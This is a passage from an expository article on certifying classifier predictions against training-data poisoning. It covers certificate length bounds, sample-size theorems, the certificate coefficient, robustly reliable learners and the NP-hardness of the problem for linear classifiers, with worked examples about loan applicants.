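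Each triangle is a block, meaning a set of records that would alone force her label if all its labels were right. In general, b + 1 blocks, no two of which share a record, are enough for a budget of b, because b wrong labels can affect at most b of them.

In this example the bank needs all six records. If the record at (40, 40) were missing, a half-plane could put everyone with a debt above 19 on its −1 side. That side would contain the applicant but only one record, at (40, 38).

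Five records labelled +1 can be enough if they form a regular pentagon with x at its centre. A line through the centre passes through at most one corner and leaves at least two on each side. Any half-plane that labels x −1 therefore also labels at least two corners −1, so it makes at least two mistakes.

Counting blocks gives the same answer. With the corners numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon, the triangles that contain the centre are 1-2-4, 1-3-4, 1-3-5, 2-3-5 and 2-4-5. Each corner is missing from two of these triangles, so if corner 1 has a wrong label, 2-3-5 and 2-4-5 are still intact. But any two of the triangles share a corner, so the pentagon can't be split into two separate blocks. A certificate needs at least one block to stay intact whichever b records are wrong, and separate blocks are only one way to ensure this.

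Four records suffice if they form a square and x is exactly where its diagonals cross, because each diagonal is then a block of two records. With real incomes and debts, an applicant will rarely be exactly on the line between two borrowers. If she is on no such line, four +1 records are never enough. A line through her and one of the records divides the other three between its two sides, so one side has at most one of them. Tilting the line slightly moves the record on it to the other side. A half-plane can then give her −1 with at most one mistake.

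For a larger budget, a regular polygon with 2b + 3 corners has at least b + 1 corners on each side of any line through its centre. With b = 50, the bank would need 103 records if they happened to surround the applicant this evenly, compared with 153 if it used 51 separate triangles.

### Large random samples

The worst-case limits apply to any training set, even one that chance or an attacker has made as unfavourable as possible. Blum and colleagues also consider a growing training set. They assume that the records are independent random draws from one population, that the true rule labels them, and that an attacker corrupts at most b of them. The only condition on x is that, at some finite size, a correctly labelled sample has a positive probability of forcing x's label. The probability that a certificate of at most (b + 1)(s₀ − 1) records exists then approaches 1 as the training set grows.

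The proof has four steps:

1. Choose a number of records m′ such that a clean random sample of that size forces the label of x with some probability above zero, even a tiny one.
2. Cut a very large sample into chunks of m′ records. With enough chunks, at least 2b + 1 of them would force the label if all labels were right. This happens with high probability, because the chunks are independent.
3. The attacker can put wrong labels into at most b of these chunks, so at least b + 1 remain clean.
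4. By the length theorem for b = 0, each clean chunk contains a block of at most s₀ − 1 records. Join b + 1 of these blocks.

A classifier that makes at most b mistakes on the joined list makes none on at least one block, and a classifier that makes no mistakes on a block must label x correctly. The true rule makes no mistakes on the list, so the other condition for a certificate also holds.

The bank doesn't need to know which chunks are clean. At most b chunks can force the wrong label, so if b + 1 chunks force the same label, at least one is clean and the label is right. For half-planes and b = 50, the bank would look for 101 chunks that force a label and could end up with 51 triangles, or 153 records.

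Blum and colleagues show that in general no sample size can bring the length below this limit. If the company scans laptops at random but can never scan the suspect one, a budget of two requires three clean scans of each of the other 499, however many scans it collects. But the limit can be much lower than the worst case for an arbitrary training set. With thresholds, a large sample that can certify x will contain b + 1 correct records on the right side of it, so the bank does not need contradictory pairs.

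The argument also shows that if clean samples can force the label of x when b = 0, large enough samples can force it for any fixed budget b. The required size depends on x and on the population.

### Half-spaces in many dimensions

For half-spaces in d dimensions, the lower bound on the worst-case certificate size grows like b × d. The upper bound that Blum and colleagues give is far higher: (d + b) raised to a power proportional to b. For the simplest case, b = 1, they ask whether a test point can be surrounded by a set of +1 records, all of them necessary, whose size is on the order of d². The point would have to stay in the convex hull after any one record is removed, but each record would need a partner such that removing both takes the point out of the hull.

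Bárány and Perles had in effect answered this question 35 years earlier, in *The Caratheodory Number for the k-Core* (1990). They studied the points that stay in the convex hull of a set after any k of its members are removed. When all the records have the label +1, these are exactly the test points for which the set is a certificate with b = k. According to the survey *Helly-type Problems* (2021), Bárány and Perles found that for k = 1 the number of members needed in the worst case is the larger of 2(d + 1) and 1 + d + ⌊d²/4⌋ (with d²/4 rounded down), so the answer is yes. Reflecting the −1 records extends the formula to mixed labels, as long as some half-space fits the whole training set.

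In 12 dimensions the formula gives 49, and the following arrangement reaches that number. The test point is at the origin, and 49 records, all labeled +1, form seven groups, each with one lead record and six ordinary ones.

- The lead record of group j has a 1 in the j-th of the last seven coordinates and 0 everywhere else.
- The ordinary records of group j have a 0 in that coordinate and −1 in the other six of the last seven. In the first five coordinates, five of these records have a single 1 in different places and 0 elsewhere, and the sixth has −1 in all five.

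The six ordinary records of a group add up to zero in the first five coordinates. In the last seven, the lead records of the other six groups can cancel the ordinary records' −1s. These 12 records therefore form a block, and there is one such block for each of the seven groups.

One wrong label can't spoil every block. If it is on an ordinary record, the blocks of the other six groups are intact. If it is on the lead record of group j, the block of group j is intact, because that block does not use its own lead record. If both the lead record and an ordinary record of group j are missing, however, the origin is outside the hull. No remaining record has a positive number in coordinate j, so the ordinary records of other groups, which have −1 there, must have weight zero in any average that equals the origin. The five ordinary records left in group j can't cancel one another in the first five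 coordinates, and the lead records have nothing left to cancel. Each of the 49 records belongs to such a pair, so a certificate for b = 1 needs all of them.

*A Lost Counterexample and a Problem on Illuminated Polytopes* (Wotzlaw and Ziegler, 2009) describes an older example of the same size. In 1974 Peter Mani constructed a 36-dimensional polytope with 49 corners, each of which lies on a diagonal through the interior. Gale duality, a technique from linear algebra, converts this polytope into 49 vectors in 12 dimensions that surround the origin in the way just described. In 1984 Daniel Marcus announced a closely related polytope with the same dimension and number of corners, but he never published it, and it seems to be lost.

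The upper bound comes from a counting problem about blocks. A minimal block for half-spaces has at most d + 1 records, and the certificate must contain enough blocks that no b records include one from every block. Paul Erdős and Tibor Gallai found the largest number of records this can require when b = 1, and Zsolt Tuza found a bound for every b. *Leray numbers of tolerance complexes* (Kim and Lew, 2021) states both results for general families of sets. For half-spaces and b = 1, the certificate needs at most ⌊((d + 3)/2)²⌋ records, even if the training set contains visible errors.

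| Dimensions d | Limit for large random samples, b = 1 | Worst case if some half-space fits all the data | Upper limit for any training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| 12 | 26 | 49 | 56 |
| 100 | 202 | 2,601 | 2,652 |

For one wrong label, the worst-case certificate size is known almost exactly and grows like d²/4, where d is the number of facts about each example. A bank with 100 facts about each borrower could need 2,601 records in the worst case, but with much more data it would probably find 202 that suffice.

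Less is known about larger budgets. Including k copies of each record in the 49-record example gives a certificate for b = 2k − 1 that still needs every record. The worst case therefore grows at least like b × d², faster than the general lower bound, which grows like b × d. When b is fixed, Tuza's upper bound grows like d to the power b + 1. In 12 dimensions with b = 3, a certificate can need 98 records, and Tuza's upper bound is 2,274.

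In the plane, however, *Helly-type Problems* gives the exact worst-case number of records for every budget b, 3(b + 1), provided that some half-plane fits all the data. For b = 50, the bank therefore never needs more than 153 records from such data. The worst-case number equals the limit for large random samples.

The counting argument also applies beyond half-spaces, because a minimal block in any class has at most s₀ records, even if contradictory sets count as blocks. Tuza's bound therefore gives an upper bound on s_b for every class with a finite hollow star number, where Blum and colleagues had only a lower bound. For thresholds with b = 1, the upper bound is four records, while the worst case requires three.

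## How much training data is needed before a certificate exists

The limits on certificate length assume that the training set as a whole forces the label of x. If it doesn't, x is outside the agreement region and has no certificate of any length. A new bank with ten records and a budget of 50 cannot certify anyone. As it collects more records, applicants enter the agreement region, some early and others very late. The argument with chunks showed that an applicant eventually enters the region if clean samples can force her label at all, but it did not show how the wait depends on her position in the population.

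### The certificate coefficient

To certify x, the records have to rule out every classifier in H that gives x the wrong label. The hardest ones to rule out are those that differ from the true rule h* on very few people, because few records count against them. Blum and colleagues assume that the records are independent draws from a distribution D, and define the certificate coefficient of x as

ε_x = inf { P[h(z) ≠ h*(z)] : h in H, h(x) ≠ h*(x) },

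where z is a random draw from D. This is the smallest share of the population on which a classifier that is wrong about x must also be wrong. The definition uses an infimum, or greatest lower bound, because there may be no single closest classifier.

Suppose the bank divides its credit scores by 100, so that they run from 0 to 1. Borrowers are spread evenly over this range, and the true cut-off is 0.5. Any threshold that gives −1 to an applicant at 0.6 has its cut-off above 0.6, so it is also wrong about everyone between 0.5 and 0.6, a tenth of the population. A cut-off just above 0.6 is wrong about hardly anyone else, so the applicant's coefficient is 0.1. For an applicant at 0.51, the coefficient is 0.01.

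The coefficient depends on the population D as well as on the distance to the cut-off. If nobody in D scores between 0.45 and 0.65, a cut-off of 0.62 is wrong about the applicant at 0.6 but about nobody in D. Her coefficient is therefore zero, and no number of records from D would certify her. A point that never appears in the data can still have a positive coefficient. If the company with 500 laptops scans laptops at random from the 499 uninfected ones, the infected laptop's coefficient is 1/499, because any other classifier in H is wrong about exactly one of the 499.

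For half-planes, the coefficient can be zero for an entire population. Suppose borrowers are spread evenly around a circle and all of them repay. A half-plane can cut off an arbitrarily short arc around any applicant on the circle. The bank can therefore never certify a new applicant there, even though a learner that predicted repayment for everyone would always be right. An applicant at the centre has a coefficient of 1/2, because any half-plane that labels her −1 is wrong about at least half the borrowers.

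For threshold classifiers and evenly spread scores, the coefficient shrinks towards zero as an applicant's score approaches the true cut-off. For linear classifiers, *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) states that no sample's agreement region contains points arbitrarily close to the true boundary.

### Counting useful records

For the applicant with a score of 0.6, only records of borrowers who scored between 0.5 and 0.6 are evidence against a cut-off just above her score. With b = 5, she needs six such records labelled +1. Each new record falls in this range with probability 0.1, so the bank needs 60 records on average.

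Six useful records are enough if all the labels are right. But an attacker who can flip five labels will flip those of useful records, so the bank needs 11 useful records to have six left with correct labels. It has to collect 110 records on average to get that many.

| Applicant's score | Certificate coefficient | Average records needed, no wrong labels | Average records needed, five flipped labels |
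|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 60 | 110 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 600 | 1,100 |

In general, b + 1 useful records are enough for a certificate if there is no attack, and 2b + 1 are enough if there is one. The bank can't tell whether an attack has happened, so it has to prepare for the larger number.

No method can guarantee the applicant's label from only ten useful records. If the attacker flips five of them, the bank sees five labels of each kind between 0.5 and 0.6. It would see the same records if the true cut-off were just above 0.6 and the attacker had flipped the other five, but the applicant's correct label would be different. Balcan and colleagues use this argument for general classes to prove that their learner is optimal, meaning that within a given budget it guarantees the label of every point for which any learner could do so.

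Averages also understate how many records a cautious bank would collect. With exactly 60 clean records, the probability that the applicant at 0.6 has a certificate is only 56%. To raise that probability to 99%, the bank needs 127 records without an attack and 197 with one.

### The sample-size theorem

For a class of VC dimension d, Blum and colleagues prove that a clean random sample of order

(b + d log(1/ε_x) + log(1/δ)) / ε_x

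puts x in the agreement region for the budget b with probability at least 1 − δ. To allow for an attack, we can replace b by 2b, which at most doubles the bound. Every classifier that is wrong about x then makes at least 2b + 1 mistakes on the clean sample, and b flipped labels can remove only b of these.

The proof is short when H is finite:

1. Take one classifier h that gives x the wrong label. By the definition of the coefficient, h is wrong about each random record with probability at least ε_x, so on m records it makes at least ε_x·m mistakes on average.
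2. A Chernoff bound limits how far a count of independent events is likely to fall below its average. Here it implies that h makes fewer than ε_x·m/2 mistakes with probability at most e^(−ε_x·m/8).
3. H contains at most |H| such classifiers. The probability that at least one of them makes so few mistakes is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, |H|·e^(−ε_x·m/8). This step is called a union bound. The sum is at most δ once m reaches 8 ln(|H|/δ)/ε_x.
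4. If m is also larger than 2b/ε_x, then ε_x·m/2 is larger than b, so every classifier that is wrong about x makes more than b mistakes.

With 1,000 classifiers, a coefficient of 0.1, b = 5 and δ = 1%, the third step requires 922 records and the fourth just over 100. With a million classifiers, the third step requires 1,474 records, only 60% more.

The union bound over H fails for thresholds because the cut-off can be any number, which makes H infinite. But thresholds can label m different scores in only m + 1 ways, and a class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most about (em/d)^d ways. Blum and colleagues imagine a second sample of the same size. They consider the event that some classifier wrong about x makes at most ε_x·m/4 mistakes on the first sample and at least twice as many on the second. The two samples are interchangeable, so such an uneven split is very unlikely for any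 one labelling, and a union bound over the possible labellings of all 2m points replaces the one over H. The term ln|H| becomes roughly d log(m/d), which leads to d log(1/ε_x) when we solve for m.

### Why none of the terms can go

The term b/ε_x arises because b + 1 training records must contradict the closest classifier that is wrong about x. The term is necessary for every class, because some classifier that is wrong about x errs on at most 2ε_x of the population. Blum and colleagues show that with only (b + 1)/(4ε_x) records, this classifier has a more than 1% chance of staying within the budget.

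The term log(1/δ)/ε_x accounts for the risk of an unlucky sample. With b = 0, the applicant at 0.6 needs only one useful record, and the bank finds one after ten records on average. But the bank needs 44 records to bring the chance of finding none below 1%, and 88 to bring it below 0.01%.

The term d log(1/ε_x)/ε_x arises because many different classifiers may be wrong about x, each exposed by different records. The company with 500 laptops, for example, has to scan each of the other 499 at least once. If it picks them at random, it needs about 3,390 scans on average, because it will scan many laptops repeatedly. When ten are left, only one scan in fifty reaches a new one. This is known as the coupon collector's problem.

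Blum and colleagues extend the example to any VC dimension d. Either the suspect laptop alone is infected, or exactly d of the other k laptops are. The suspect's coefficient ε_x is d/k, and the company can certify the infection only when fewer than d of the others remain unscanned. Using a lemma from *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020), they show that after (k/2) log(k/d) random scans, the probability that d or more remain unscanned is still at least 1%. That number of scans equals d log(1/ε_x)/(2ε_x).

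So the bound is tight for the worst class of each VC dimension, but some classes need less data. Thresholds, for example, do not need the third term. On clean data, any record that a cut-off just above an applicant's score misclassifies is also misclassified by every higher cut-off, so records that rule out the first cut-off rule out all the higher ones. That is why 127 records were enough for the applicant at 0.6, although the general proof would require many more.

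### Certifying many applicants with one sample

A bank may want to certify most of its applicants from the same records. Blum and colleagues observe that the sample size needed for one applicant with a coefficient of at least ε is also enough for all such applicants together. A classifier that mislabels any of them is wrong about at least a share ε of the population, and the proof already covers all such classifiers at once. In the threshold example with ε = 0.1, a single sample certifies everyone who scores below 0.4 or at least 0.6, which is 80% of the population.

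At most a share θε of the population has a certificate coefficient below ε, where θ is the disagreement coefficient. To define θ, let D(r) be the share of the population on whom at least two classifiers disagree, counting only classifiers that differ from h* on at most a share r of the population. Then θ is the largest value of D(r)/r over all r above ε. For thresholds on evenly spread scores, θ is 2. For half-spaces through the origin and points spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, θ is at most π√d.

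From this, Balcan and colleagues calculate that a learner in nine dimensions can still guarantee the labels of over 80% of points when 1% of the data is poisoned and the sample is large enough to keep the sampling error to 0.1%. Twice the poisoned share plus the sampling error is 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.021, and multiplying this by π√9 gives just under 0.2, the maximum share of points without a guarantee.

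In this example, up to 0.5% of the records may be wrong, so the budget b grows with the training set, and beyond some point more data stops helping. For large samples, applicants are safe from an attack only if their coefficient is above 0.01, so those who score between 0.49 and 0.51 remain exposed however much loan data the bank collects. If b is instead a fixed number of records, every applicant with a positive coefficient eventually gets a certificate.

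When b = 0, there is also a bound that does not depend on the population. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) shows that after m clean records, the share of the population still outside the agreement region is at most of order (s + log(1/δ))/m. Here s is the star number of the class, which is defined like the hollow star number, except that the centre of the star must be a classifier in H. Thresholds have s = 2, and 100 records leave about 2% of applicants uncertified on average. Half-planes have an infinite star number, and the population on the circle shows why no population-independent bound can hold for them.

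If the bank has to pay for each label, for example by sending an investigator to confirm the outcome of a loan, it can save money by choosing which labels to buy. In Balcan and colleagues' method, the learner goes through the records in order and buys a label only when the classifiers that make at most b errors on the labels bought so far disagree about that record. The labels it buys protect as many points against attack as all m labels could. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs θ(b + d) labels. The saving can disappear when b is a large share of the data, because an attacker who knows the order can corrupt the first b labels the learner buys.

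### Keeping only the records near x

The sample-size theorem also gives an upper bound on the length of a certificate, because the whole sample is a certificate once it forces the label of x. This bound is very loose when the coefficient is tiny, and Blum and colleagues give an example where the bank can get a much shorter certificate by discarding data.

Let H be the class of all half-spaces in d dimensions, and let the data be spread evenly over a ball of radius 1. Every point has the label +1, and x is halfway between the centre and the surface. A half-space can give x the label −1 by cutting off the cap beyond x. This cap fits inside a ball of radius √3/2, or about 0.87, centred at x, so it contains at most a fraction 0.87^d of the data. In 100 dimensions, that is less than one record in a million. The coefficient is exponentially small in d, so the theorem requires an exponentially large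 sample.

Now suppose the bank keeps only the records within distance 1/2 of x. These are spread evenly over a smaller ball centred at x, and any half-space that labels x as −1 mislabels at least half of that ball. The coefficient for the remaining records is therefore 1/2, and by the theorem, on the order of b + d of them are enough to form a certificate.

This is close to the best possible. The tilting argument that ruled out four records in the plane shows that at least 2b + d + 1 records are needed, unless they line up with x in some special way. With b = 50 and d = 30, the minimum is 131 records, whereas 51 separate blocks of 31 records would require 1,581.

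Discarding data in this way, called rejection sampling, does not weaken the proof, because any selection from the training set contains at most b wrong labels. An attacker who knows x may, however, have put all b of them close to it. The bank also has to collect more data. The smaller ball has half the radius and therefore 1/2^d of the volume, so the bank keeps one record in 2^d. Blum and colleagues call the required sample only polynomially larger than before, which is correct because 2^d is at most the fifth power of 1/ε_x. But a bank with 30 facts about each borrower would keep only about one record in a billion.

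### Choosing the weights

In the general version, the bank keeps a record at the point z with some probability w(z) between 0 and 1. The records that remain follow a new distribution, in which x may have a larger coefficient. Blum and colleagues allow any function w that keeps enough of the data, meaning that the share it keeps is at least 1 divided by some polynomial in b, d and 1/ε_x. They write ε*_x for the supremum of the coefficients that such weights can achieve. With probability 1 − δ, a sample of polynomial size then contains a certificate of order

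(b + d log(1/ε*_x) + log(1/δ)) / ε*_x.

How much reweighting helps depends on the class and the population. If the company scanned one of its 499 other laptops only once in 10,000 scans, the infected laptop's coefficient would be 0.0001. The company could raise it to 1/499 by discarding most of the scans of the rest. No weights can raise it further, because 499 shares that add up to 1 cannot all be larger than 1/499. Blum and colleagues point out that some such limit is unavoidable. If reweighting could always raise the coefficient to a constant, it would produce certificates shorter than the lower bound for large random samples allows.

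The theorem assumes that somebody picks nearly the best weights, which requires knowing D, and Blum and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption". The coefficient also depends on h*, which the bank is trying to learn. In the ball example, the right choice was obvious only because we knew that the data filled the ball evenly and that the true boundary did not cross it.

A certificate can be valid even if the bank guesses D wrong, because whether the remaining records force the label of x depends only on H and b. The bank can therefore try any weights and check the result, but without knowing D it has no assurance that the attempt will succeed.

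Blum and colleagues leave open whether a general procedure could find nearly optimal weights from the data alone. They suggest something like AdaBoost, which trains a series of classifiers, each time giving more weight to the records that earlier ones got wrong. A version for certificates might find the classifier that mislabels x with the lowest weighted number of mistakes, give more weight to the records it gets wrong, and repeat. Their note on the paper's November 2025 revision mentions a new reference for their other open question, on the length of certificates for half-spaces, but nothing on this one.

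## Finding a certificate and checking it

A bank that does not know the population can still search for certificates in the records it holds. It first decides whether those records certify the applicant. If so, it picks a short list of them to show her, and she checks that the list forces the label. The difficulty of these steps depends mostly on the hypothesis class. Thresholds require only sorting scores and counting, but for linear classifiers with many facts per borrower, even deciding whether the records certify the applicant can be computationally infeasible.

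### Deciding whether the data certify the applicant

Let k₊ be the fewest mistakes on the training set of any classifier in H that gives x the label +1, and let k₋ be the same number for classifiers that give x the label −1. The training set certifies the label +1 for a budget of b exactly when

k₊ ≤ b < k₋.

The left-hand inequality means that some classifier stays within the budget, and the right-hand one means that no classifier with the label −1 does.

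Suppose k₊ is 38 and k₋ is 61 for one applicant. The bank's 10,000 records certify that she will repay for every budget from 38 to 60. With a budget of 61, classifiers of both kinds are allowed, so the records certify neither label. The largest budget for which the data certify a label is therefore one less than the fewest mistakes made by any classifier that gives her the other label. With a budget below 38, no classifier in H is allowed, so one of the bank's premises must be false. If k₊ and k₋ are equal, the full data certify neither label for any budget.

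Balcan and colleagues used this comparison to build a robustly reliable learner, which outputs a label y and a level η for each test point. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule belongs to H and the attacker has corrupted at most a share η of the training set. A negative η means there is no guarantee. For the applicant above, the output would be +1 with η = 0.6%, or 60 records. The bank does not have to set a budget in advance, and the applicant can judge for herself whether more than 60 records are corrupted.

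The idea predates concern about poisoning. In 1988, Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan proposed learners that either answer correctly or output "I don't know", and Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener later studied the same requirement as perfect selective classification. Both pairs assumed clean data, so b is zero and the learner can answer whenever all classifiers that fit every record give x the same label. Balcan and colleagues extended this to data with a limited number of corrupted records.

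To compute k₊ and k₋, they assume that the bank has an ERM ("empirical risk minimisation") oracle, a procedure that finds a classifier in H with the fewest mistakes on any given training set. The oracle can't be told which label to give x, but adding copies of x to the training set can force the label. To find k₋ when it has m records, the bank adds m + 1 copies of x with the label −1 and runs the oracle on the enlarged set. Any classifier that labels x as +1 makes at least m + 1 mistakes on the copies, while one that labels x as −1 makes at most m mistakes in total. The oracle therefore returns a classifier that labels x as −1, and k₋ is the number of mistakes it makes on the original records. The bank finds k₊ the same way, using copies with the label +1.

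The bank can skip one of the two runs if it has already found the classifier with the fewest mistakes overall, because that classifier gives the smaller of the two numbers for every applicant. The other run still means retraining for each new applicant, which Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, call "generally impractical". In some cases, their learner can do most of the computation before any applicant arrives. In one such case, each borrower has a single score, and classifiers may switch between +1 and −1 several times along the scale. For each position on the scale and each number of mistakes up to b, the learner stores the fewest switches a classifier needs for the records on the left, and the same for the records on the right. When an applicant arrives, the learner only has to try the b + 1 ways of dividing the permitted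 mistakes between the two sides.

An ERM oracle also helps with guarantees about overall accuracy. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) describes an algorithm that calls the oracle on the order of 1/ε⁴ times and reaches an overall error of at most the corrupted share of the data plus ε. This bound on average error does not guarantee that any individual label is correct.

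### Which applicants a learner can protect

The numbers k₊ and k₋ describe the data that the bank has, after any attack. A bank that is deciding whether to use the system may want to know which applicants would keep a guarantee under every possible attack. Balcan and colleagues give a learner that guarantees the label of an applicant x under every attack on b records if every classifier that is wrong about x differs from the true rule on more than 2b of the clean records. The argument with ten useful records in the previous section shows that no learner can give this guarantee to any other applicant.

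For random samples, they also state the result in terms of the population. Once the sample has on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² records, where d is the VC dimension, a certificate coefficient above 2η + ε for x is enough, with probability 1 − δ. A matching negative result replaces 2η + ε with 2η − ε, so the two bounds converge as the sample grows.

The bank cannot apply this test because it has neither the clean records nor the true rule, but it can apply a stricter test to the data it holds. If all classifiers with at most 3b mistakes on these data agree on x, then x would have kept its guarantee under any attack within the budget. This is because a classifier that differs from the true rule on at most 2b clean records makes at most 2b mistakes on them, and the attack can add at most b more. With b = 50, the applicant in the example would need a k₋ above 150 to pass. Hers is 61, so she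 has a certificate now, but the bank cannot be sure that she would have had one if the attacker had chosen different records.

### Why linear classifiers are hard

All of this assumes an ERM oracle. The bank can build one for thresholds by sorting the scores and trying each gap between them as a cut-off, but it generally cannot build an efficient one for linear classifiers.

Gupta and colleagues define the robustness of the data as the fewest training labels that must change for a linear classifier to fit every record and give x a chosen label. When the chosen label is −1, this number equals k₋, because a classifier with k₋ mistakes fits the data perfectly once those k₋ labels change. They set out to prove that deciding whether the robustness is below a given threshold is NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems in a reasonable time for all large inputs, and a fast method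 for one of them would solve thousands of others.

Their proof starts from a known NP-complete problem called vertex cover. Imagine a city that wants cameras at as few street corners as possible, but with a camera on at least one end of every street. For a city with n corners, Gupta and colleagues construct a training set in which every record has n + 1 numbers, all of them 0 except for the following:

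- The record for corner i has a 1 in position i, and its label is −1.
- The record for the street between corners i and j has a 1 in positions i, j and n + 1, and its label is +1.
- The test point x has a 1 in position n + 1.

A linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin multiplies each number in a record by a weight and outputs the sign of the total. The record for a street is the sum of the records for its two corners and the test point x. If a classifier gives both corners and x the label −1, all three totals are negative, so the street's total is also negative and the classifier mislabels the street. Therefore, for every street, any classifier that gives x the label −1 mislabels either the street or at least one of its corners. The city can cover all the streets by putting a camera at every mislabeled corner and at one end of every mislabeled street, which takes no more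 cameras than the classifier makes mistakes.

Conversely, any placement of cameras that covers the city yields a classifier with weight 3 for each corner with a camera and −1 for the other corners and the last position. This classifier is wrong only about the corners with cameras. So k₋ equals the smallest number of cameras that can cover the city. In a city with three corners and a street between each pair, k₋ is 2, and the six records certify the label +1 for b = 1 but not for b = 2.

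The published proof also allows classifiers with a constant term, but it has a gap in that case. A classifier that adds up the n + 1 numbers and subtracts 2 gets every corner and every street right and still gives x the label −1, whatever the city looks like. Adding n all-zero records labeled +1 closes the gap. A classifier that gets these records wrong makes at least n mistakes, which is no better than putting a camera at every corner. If a classifier gets them right, its constant cannot be negative, and the original argument works. The classifier built from the cameras then needs a small positive constant, such as 0.5.

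In these examples, some linear classifier fits all the records perfectly and labels x as +1, so the difficulty does not come from messy data.

### When the problem is easier

The construction needs one number per street corner, so it does not show that the problem is hard for a bank that knows only two or three facts about each borrower. If all the records have the label +1, k₋ is the Tukey depth of x, which statisticians have studied for decades. *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Tverberg Partitions* (2020) defines it as the fewest points in any closed half-space that contains x, and gives an algorithm that computes it directly in the plane.

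The work grows quickly with the number of dimensions. *Fast implementation of the Tukey depth* (2014) starts from an exact method that tries one direction for every choice of p − 1 records, where p is the number of dimensions. For 10,000 records, that is 10,000 directions in two dimensions and about 50 million in three. With 30 facts per borrower, and so 30 dimensions, it is about 10⁸⁵. The paper's own algorithm tries fewer directions and is fastest when the depth is small.

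Assumptions about the data distribution also help. Balcan and colleagues give a polynomial-time learner for linear classifiers through the origin when the data come from an isotropic log-concave distribution. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave, as with normal distributions and uniform distributions over convex regions. It is isotropic if it has mean zero and the same variance in every direction. The attacker controls each record independently with probability η, so it can insert bad records but cannot choose which good ones to remove.

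Their learner works in two steps:

1. It runs a modified version of an algorithm that Awasthi, Balcan and Long published in 2017. This finds a linear classifier whose error is at most a constant times η. In such populations, two linear classifiers that rarely disagree have boundaries at a small angle to each other, so the true boundary lies within an angle of order η of the one the algorithm found.
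2. It guarantees the label of x if x is so far from the boundary it found that tilting the boundary by that angle could not change the label. It offers no guarantee for points very far from the centre, where a small tilt moves the boundary a long way.

The share of the population without a guarantee is η√d, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the distribution. Quadrupling the number of facts about each borrower roughly doubles this share. Balcan and colleagues also prove a lower bound that differs from this only by a constant factor in how far a classifier may be from the true rule.

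The result does not conflict with the hardness proof, because the training sets built from street maps look nothing like random samples from such a population. But an applicant gets less from this learner than from a certificate, because the guarantee can fail if the sample is unlucky or the population has a different shape, and she receives no list of records to check for herself.

### Bounding the number instead

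For data of unknown shape, Gupta and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound on the number of mistakes. They begin with an exact formulation as an integer program. The unknowns are the weights and constant term of a linear classifier, plus a variable δᵢ for each record, which must be 0 or 1. The program minimises the sum of the δᵢ under two requirements:

- The classifier gives x the chosen label.
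- For each record, δᵢ is 0 if the classifier gets the record right and 1 if it gets it wrong.

They use a large constant M to express the second requirement as linear inequalities. The inequality for record i requires the classifier to get that record right, unless δᵢ is 1, in which case the term Mδᵢ is large enough that the inequality holds anyway. If the δᵢ could take any value between 0 and 1, this would be a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of unknowns. Restricting them to 0 and 1 makes the solving time grow exponentially in the worst case. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) had already applied a standard method for integer programs to Tukey depth.

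Solving the full program is too slow for large training sets, so Gupta and colleagues split the records at random into parts, solve the program exactly for each part and add up the results. The sum can't exceed the true number, k₋, because a classifier that makes k₋ mistakes on the whole set makes at least the minimum number of mistakes in each part. The sum may be much too low, because each part can have its own best classifier, while a single classifier must fit the full data.

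To find an upper bound, they add m + 1 copies of x with the chosen label, as Balcan and colleagues do, and train a linear classifier. They repeat this ten times and keep the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the original records. Ordinary training minimises a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes, so it may miss the best classifier, but any classifier that gives x the chosen label still provides an upper bound.

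Only the lower bound can support a certificate. If a bank used ordinary training as its ERM oracle, it might find 61 mistakes where the true minimum is 45, and wrongly claim a guarantee for a budget of 50. The upper bound is useful to an attacker, or to a bank that wants to know when to stop looking for a certificate.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on 15 datasets, on a computer with eight processor cores. Computing the upper bound took less than two minutes per test point on average, and computing the lower bound took less than four. At four minutes each, the 8,905 test points in the largest dataset would take almost 25 days. The table gives the average bounds for six of the datasets. In the last two, the language model BERT had converted each text into 768 numbers.

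| Dataset | Numbers per record | Records | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.79 |
| Letters | 16 | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.16 |
| Loans | 18 | 11,200 | 111.21 | 3,548.16 |
| Census income | 41 | 80,136 | 87.19 | 2,542.06 |
| SST (BERT) | 768 | 6,920 | 0.00 | 1,141.54 |
| Emo (BERT) | 768 | 11,678 | 560.45 | 2,153.26 |

The bounds are far apart. For Emo, the average lower bound is 26% of the average upper bound, and for each of the other 14 datasets it is less than 4%. In four datasets it rounds to zero. Some individual lower bounds are still useful despite the low averages. In the census data, the lower bound is zero for most test points but above 500 for 5% of them.

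Splitting the data is part of the problem. In d dimensions, a linear classifier can give any labels to d records and a test point, unless the points are specially arranged. A part with d records or fewer therefore usually adds nothing to the sum. The smallest number of parts that Gupta and colleagues mention is 20, which for SST means 346 records per part, far fewer than d = 768. The high figure for Emo is hard to reconcile with this unless many of its records are duplicates or otherwise depend on one another.

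A certificate also needs some classifier that stays within the budget. A high lower bound shows only that every classifier that gives x the other label exceeds it. The bank can show that such a classifier exists by training one and counting its mistakes, but on noisy data the count may be too high. For one set of tweets, the upper bound averages 4,256 out of 18,000 records, and a linear classifier would probably get many of those records wrong whichever label it gave x.

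### Picking out a short list

If the full training set certifies the applicant, the bank can shorten the certificate by going through the records one at a time. It removes each record, tests whether the remaining records still force the label, and puts the record back only if they don't.

In the six-record example, with −1 at 20, 30 and 40 and +1 at 60, 70 and 80, the full set certifies the label +1 for a score of 75 when b = 1. The bank can drop the three −1 records. It keeps the record at 60 because, without it, a cut-off of 77 would make only one mistake. It keeps the record at 70 for the same reason. It can drop the record at 80, which leaves the records at 60 and 70 as the certificate.

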